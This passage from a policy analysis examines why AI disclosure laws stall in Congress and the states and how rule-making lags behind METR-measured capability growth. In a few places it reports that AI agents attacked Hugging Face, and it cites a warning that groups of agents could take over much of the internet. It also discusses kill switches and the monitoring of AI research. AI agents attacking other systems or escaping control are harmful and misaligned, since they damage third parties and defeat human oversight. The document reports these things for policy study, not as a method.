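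An experiment would show most clearly whether publicity changes what companies do. California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics. For each company, a state office, or even a watchdog group, could pick five of these topics at random and publish a plain comparison of the company's safeguards with its competitors', then do the same for the other five a year later. Five companies would give 50 combinations of company and topic, half of them publicised in the first year. Assessors who didn't know which combinations were publicised first would then use audits, outside tests and documents to judge where the companies' actual practices had improved.

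This experiment would resemble the mine study because the information would already be public and only the attention to it would change. If safeguards improved more on the publicised topics, disclosure advocates would have direct evidence from AI companies. If they didn't, the case for relying on publicity would be much weaker, although the comparison could miss a real effect if a company revised its whole framework at once. Researchers would also need to record each company's practices before the experiment began, and before 1 January 2027 if they want a baseline from before New York's law takes effect.

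## Why disclosure laws stall or arrive weakened

Since 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and some have also proposed federal disclosure duties. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither. Each effort has hindered the other because the main House proposal of 2026 combined them in one bill.

### Preemption in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal infrastructure money and then negotiated a shorter version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from that compromise because it might still have overridden state protections for children and creative workers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

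Later that year, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. They gave up in December after members of both parties objected, and President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days later.

The next attempt to preempt state laws offered the states' supporters a federal disclosure requirement in return. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like California's. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models,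 but states could still have regulated how people use and deploy them.

The draft bill would have displaced AB 2013, California's law on training data. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

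The draft's penalties were much tougher than those in the state laws. A developer could have owed up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Safety groups objected anyway. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". His group had already started an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state.

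The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. A three-year override of state law is a natural compromise, but it gives companies uniform rules only for that period and leaves states powerless during years that safety groups consider especially dangerous.

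Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill kept the three-year override. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), only the very largest developers would have needed licensed outside verifiers. The Commerce Department could have changed the compute threshold by rule, and state attorneys general could have asked to receive incident reports.

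By December, Trahan's revised bill and the two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, all left stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan may have lost a partner over it, since Obernolte isn't formally on the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking. But the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, so some Republicans will evidently support federal rules that don't preempt stronger state laws.

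| Date | Bill | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Senate removed the ban, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Federal override | Leaders left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Trahan revised the bill |
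| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws stay in force | Not passed |

Trahan had several reasons to drop preemption. Safety groups and some Democrats had attacked it. Democrats also won the House in the November elections, so from January Trahan will no longer need a Republican partner to get a hearing.

### Committees and the calendar

A bill can have support and still never get a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The majority's leaders control the floor schedule, and Speaker Mike Johnson had just said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

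Lack of time doesn't fully explain the delay, because the House made time to address voters' anger about electricity bills. On 16 September it passed a bill on what data centres should pay for the new power they need, according to the Associated Press.

Bills on frontier AI also fall under more than one committee's jurisdiction. The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Four of the bill's six sponsors sat on Energy and Commerce, which gave it some help there. Sending a bill to two committees gives two chairs a chance to change or delay it, though it doesn't prove that the committees are rivals.

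The rivalry is clearer in the choice of regulator, because a committee usually oversees the agencies in its field. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to do the work "out in the open" rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns. Members who want more oversight have therefore split their support among three departments.

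Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill stalled less than three weeks after the bill appeared to be gaining momentum. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. The Republican leader, John Thune, was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations at that point and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

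Thune and Klobuchar's bill built on one that the committee had approved in the previous Congress, which ended before that bill became law. Every unfinished bill expires when a new Congress begins, and the next one begins in January 2027. The three December proposals are therefore mostly drafts for 2027, when their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The president and the new majority

Trump's position makes disclosure laws harder to pass. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. His administration has used some of that power to hold back models, so he mainly objects to Congress writing binding rules.

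Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but not by enough to override a presidential veto on their own. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, says in a letter that the party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). With 56, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes normally required to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans if every senator voted, as well as two-thirds of the House.

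Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggests that Democrats could get around a veto by attaching AI rules to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass each year. This may not work, since Republicans tried the same thing for preemption in 2025 and failed. Mills still thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

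The new Democratic majority in the House can also get some disclosure without passing a law. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The companies could ignore that letter, but from January Democrats will run the committees and can compel executives to testify. A hearing won't produce regular, comparable reports, but it could reveal incidents that the state laws' narrow definitions exclude.

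AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Hickenlooper complained that the chamber was "acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI with its own resources. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, responded by proposing a joint House-Senate committee. He also promised to advance bills requiring independent evaluation and holding developers liable (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

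A new committee might develop the expertise that existing ones lack, but it won't speed anything up if its proposals must still pass through them. The Senate had some experience of this in 2023, when Majority Leader Schumer conducted much of its work on AI in private meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake.

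### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

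AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to one congressional primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not produce a nominee opposed to regulation.

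After that, the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one of the few exceptions, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. By Fortune's count, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

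Money may still affect AI law despite these results. A state legislator who saw a group spend $8.1 million against Bores may hesitate to write the next RAISE Act, and no record would show that influence. The totals also exclude ordinary lobbying. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, adds that groups that don't disclose their donors probably spent much more than public filings show.

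### What New York's governor obtained

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. Instead of signing a bill as written or vetoing it, a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature's leaders agree to pass a second one that changes it. The threat of a veto gives the governor most of the leverage in these negotiations.

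Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless she could replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise she reached with Bores before signing it on 19 December.

| | Passed by the legislature | After bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release a model that it finds would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but large developers must assess and report catastrophic risk |
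| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered | Not covered |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To a new state office within 72 hours |
| Harm that counts | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

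For the company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 0.5% of revenue to 0.05%. The loss of the ban on release was more important in principle, because it was the only provision that could have blocked the release of a dangerous model. But the ban depended on the developer's own judgment of the risk, so a company that judged its model safe could still have released it.

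Bores kept the 72-hour deadline, and the final law added a register of large developers and a fee that they pay. Lawmakers had removed independent audits and whistleblower protection before the bill reached Hochul, so she was not responsible for every weakness.

### The EU's AI Omnibus

The European Union delayed part of its AI Act rather than weakening the text. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay these rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. EU lawmakers agreed to a postponement.

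They left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The AI Office gained its power to enforce those duties on the day the high-risk rules would have started. The European Commission also opened confidential channels where employees, and businesses that build on the models, can report suspected violations.

The duties on general-purpose models were probably easier to keep in force because they had applied for a year and the Code of Practice already explained how to meet them. The most demanding duties also affect only a few large companies, most of which had signed the Code. The high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers that were still waiting for instructions. A disclosure law for a few rich developers seems much easier to defend than a broad law on how everyone uses AI.

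### What the summer's incidents changed

The politics of AI moved quickly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. By mid-September, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. "I've never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation," said Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff. John Kennedy, a conservative Republican senator from Louisiana, prepared a bill requiring developers to build in a way to shut their systems down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar requirement.

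Some Republicans also broke with the president. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to regulate itself first and Congress to write some of the results into law later. Hawley wanted to formalise the testing the administration was already doing.

The incidents, which included an attack by AI agents on another company, changed what members said and what they put in their bills, but neither chamber voted on a frontier safety bill that autumn. Even in mid-September, when alarm was highest, Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

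The incidents are also hard to separate from the anger over data centres. More than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg. The question combined the two subjects, and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that lower electricity bills matter more to voters than better incident reports.

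### Influence, disagreement or caution

New York's weakened act and the millions spent against Bores are evidence that industry influence delays disclosure laws, but influence explains Congress's inaction less well. Leading the Future's main goal was a national rule that overrides state laws, and Congress has refused to pass one under either party's proposals. The leading companies also disagree with each other, and Congress didn't respond when several of their chief executives asked for a slowdown. Money is probably more effective at blocking a law than at passing one, because a bill's opponents need to win at only one stage.

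Disagreement among lawmakers fits the federal record better. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. But they have disagreed more about who should regulate than about disclosure itself. Illinois legislators could not override other states' laws and did not have to satisfy a hostile president. When they considered similar duties, with audits added, no member of the Illinois House voted against the bill.

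Ordinary caution best explains the EU's delay, since enforcing rules before companies knew how to follow them made little sense. In Washington, the case for waiting sounds more like an excuse. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's unfinished work on elections and the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Congress does have limited time, but party leaders decide how to use it.

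The new Congress will partly test these explanations. If a disclosure bill that doesn't preempt state laws still can't attract four or five Republican senators, preemption was not the main obstacle.

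## How fast the rules move compared with the models

California's SB 53 went from a new bill to enforceable duties in just under a year. The same process took more than five years for the European Union's rules on general-purpose models.

| Rules | Introduction | Signature | First duty | First enforceable duty | Months from signature to enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 3 |
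| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 (final text 27 March 2026) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 12 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits only | By May 2026, when it passed | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 18 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 26 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | None yet | About 18 months after enactment | About 18 months after enactment | 18, for most duties |

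The EU's total is a little unfair, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. According to the European Commission, the AI Office also used the year before enforcement to collect information from providers and discuss with them how to improve their practices.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, and Congress has not yet passed the bill. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, those duties would begin in January 2029.

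### The 3.6-month doubling time

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

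Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months/3.6)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon becomes about 10 times as long in 12 months and 32 times as long in 18. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, so after 18 months at this rate they would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time human work.

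METR's own endpoints give a slower rate than one doubling every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later. That 27-fold increase is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At the faster rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to 47 hours.

Part of the difference is rounding. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the starting point at about 50 minutes, which lowers the doubling time to 4.0 months. The rest probably comes from the method, since METR fits a trend to many models while the endpoint calculation uses only two. The 27-hour figure also comes from newer, harder tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the trend somewhat.

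Single measurements are also very noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The difference between 27 and 47 hours is small by comparison.

The doubling time itself seems more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But because growth compounds, changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction would change the 32-fold growth to 23-fold or 47-fold.

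METR (2026) found that time horizons on its original tasks doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The EU took 51 months to get from its first proposal to its first duty for general-purpose models. At seven months per doubling, horizons would have grown about 156-fold in that time. The recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months does not fit those earlier years, because it would have produced growth of more than 18,000-fold, far more than occurred.

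| Wait | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 4.2 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 20 times | 6 times |

An 18-month delay was therefore a much smaller problem a few years ago. Legislators who copy the usual waiting periods from older laws now accept several times more change in the technology than their predecessors did, even at the slower of the two recent rates.

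### What a time horizon doesn't measure

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone, and models often finish much faster than people. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faster progress on three measures that focus mainly on programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

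METR-style estimates can differ greatly from results on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from a separate index of AI capability. But it fits METR's own finding that models do worse on messier tasks, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 32-fold longer horizon is 32 times as useful.

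The same proportional increase in task length can add more difficulty for AI models at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

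The formula's biggest omission for lawmakers is harm. A model's danger also depends on what systems it can reach, how good its safeguards are and whether it behaves as its developer intends. MIT students obtained a list of candidate pandemic pathogens in less than an hour, using chatbots much weaker than today's. A model that could do months of programming might be fairly safe in a well-isolated system. Nobody has measured a doubling time for risk, so legislators can't use the formula to work out how much more dangerous a delay will be. They can use it only to get a rough idea of how different the models will be from the ones they had in mind.

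### How a law goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was meant for, because the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. *The Closing Window* estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. Suppose a capability took 10^26 operations, the threshold in the US state laws, when SB 53 came into force in January 2026. At the slowest rate, a developer could reach the same capability with 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 by January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. At the fastest rate, 1.7 × 10^24 would be enough after one year, well below the EU's threshold too.

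The leading developers will probably stay above the threshold, because they keep spending more on training. The models that fall below it will mostly be those that match last year's leading models at a lower cost. This hardly matters if the law is meant to watch for abilities that no model has had before, but it matters a great deal if the concern is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, which is no less dangerous when a smaller company offers it.

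Replacing compute with another measure may create a similar problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could respect a limit on loss and still make its model considerably more capable. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply.

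The timing of the duties can also become outdated. Transparency reports are due when a developer releases a model, but some of the most important risks now arise earlier, when the developer uses the model to build the next one. Anthropic let METR study how much its models were speeding up its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz adds that the change is much harder to see from public models alone.

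Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

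None of this would by itself require a transparency report under SB 53, and the public can't read the quarterly internal-use summaries that Anthropic sends to California. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

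A legislature could require developers to report on the pace of their internal research without waiting for a model release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Adding these measurements to the quarterly summaries would be useful if every developer used the same definitions. Some of the figures could be public, since Anthropic has already published its own.

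Yearly updates, such as framework reviews and California's incident summaries, are the other weak point. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold between updates. The 30-day rule for material changes to a framework doesn't solve this, because it applies when a company changes its practices, not when its models become more capable.

### Ways to keep the rules current

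California's yearly review of definitions is the slowest remedy, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. If developers found a way around the definition of a frontier model in February 2027, just after the first recommendations, the department might not address it until January 2028. A bill passed later that year would normally take effect in January 2029, 23 months and more than six doublings after developers found the loophole. However, the legislature can act without waiting for the department, and an urgency bill takes effect immediately if two-thirds of each house votes for it.

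Rulemaking is faster than legislation. New York's office must normally give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. If drafting and review took four more months, models' time horizons would grow about threefold before the rule was ready, compared with tenfold in a year. The office can also adopt a temporary emergency rule immediately if public safety requires it. But the office could probably only ask for new reports on internal research, not forbid that research.

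The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without a full legislative revision of the AI Act. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate an individual dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This is a better design than California's, since the people who notice that a definition has failed can also correct it. However, the Commission can use these powers only to decide which models count as posing systemic risk, not to create new duties for them.

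The Code of Practice is easier to revise than the Act, and the AI Office is due to review it at least every two years. At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow a hundredfold in that time, so the office would do well to review the Code more often. However, companies joined voluntarily and could refuse to sign a stricter version.

Legislators could also write the adjustment into the statute. A threshold could start at 10^26 operations and fall by a factor of three every January, unless an agency found that it had begun to cover harmless models. The law would then cover more small developers, but SB 53 requires little of companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

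Emergency powers, such as the EU's power to withdraw a model or the halting orders in the SAFE AI Act, work fastest. But officials can use them only when they know about a danger, and in July OpenAI itself took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A power to halt models is therefore of little use without prompt incident reports.

### Slowing development instead

The gap would also shrink if the models improved more slowly. On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the state legislators behind the recent California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with outside bodies verifying compliance. They didn't offer this as a replacement for legislation. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they thought AI's progress was "likely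 to exceed the current speed of government action".

Pressure also came from inside the companies. Days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive then published the fullest case for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

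If that estimate is right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. New York's law would be in force by then, but the first Illinois audits would still be months away. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin too late even if Congress had passed it the day the essay appeared.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

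Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown. Gibson reports that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

Even a partial slowdown in development could help lawmakers, because growth depends on the length of the delay divided by the doubling time. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, horizons would grow less than sixfold during an 18-month delay instead of 32-fold. Legislators could get the same result without slowing development by cutting the delay to nine months. California's delay was shorter still, as the duties in SB 53 began three months after Newsom signed it.

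In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and still preparing to go public, and that all the proposals would benefit it. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, evaluators at Anthropic would earn much less than the people around them and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

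The redactions in METR's assessment partly support this objection, since Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. METR did keep the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it used that right. Outside evaluation on a company's terms is still better than none while the laws catch up, but it shouldn't be a reason to delay them.

Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively. This may be the most practical answer to slow legislation, because a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices doesn't depend on how developers train their models. California sued OpenAI under laws of that kind less than four months after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But a lawsuit comes after the event and can take years, so it can't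 replace rules that apply before a model is in use.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay instead outlines a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without human control, and a slower overall pace. Amodei also welcomes the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

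A compulsory slowdown would have to go through the same legislatures that already move too slowly. Amodei complained about their pace in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Companies could agree on voluntary limits much sooner, but Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements, with outside verification as a condition. The bill would be much shorter than any of the three December proposals, and companies could use the exemption as soon as it became law.
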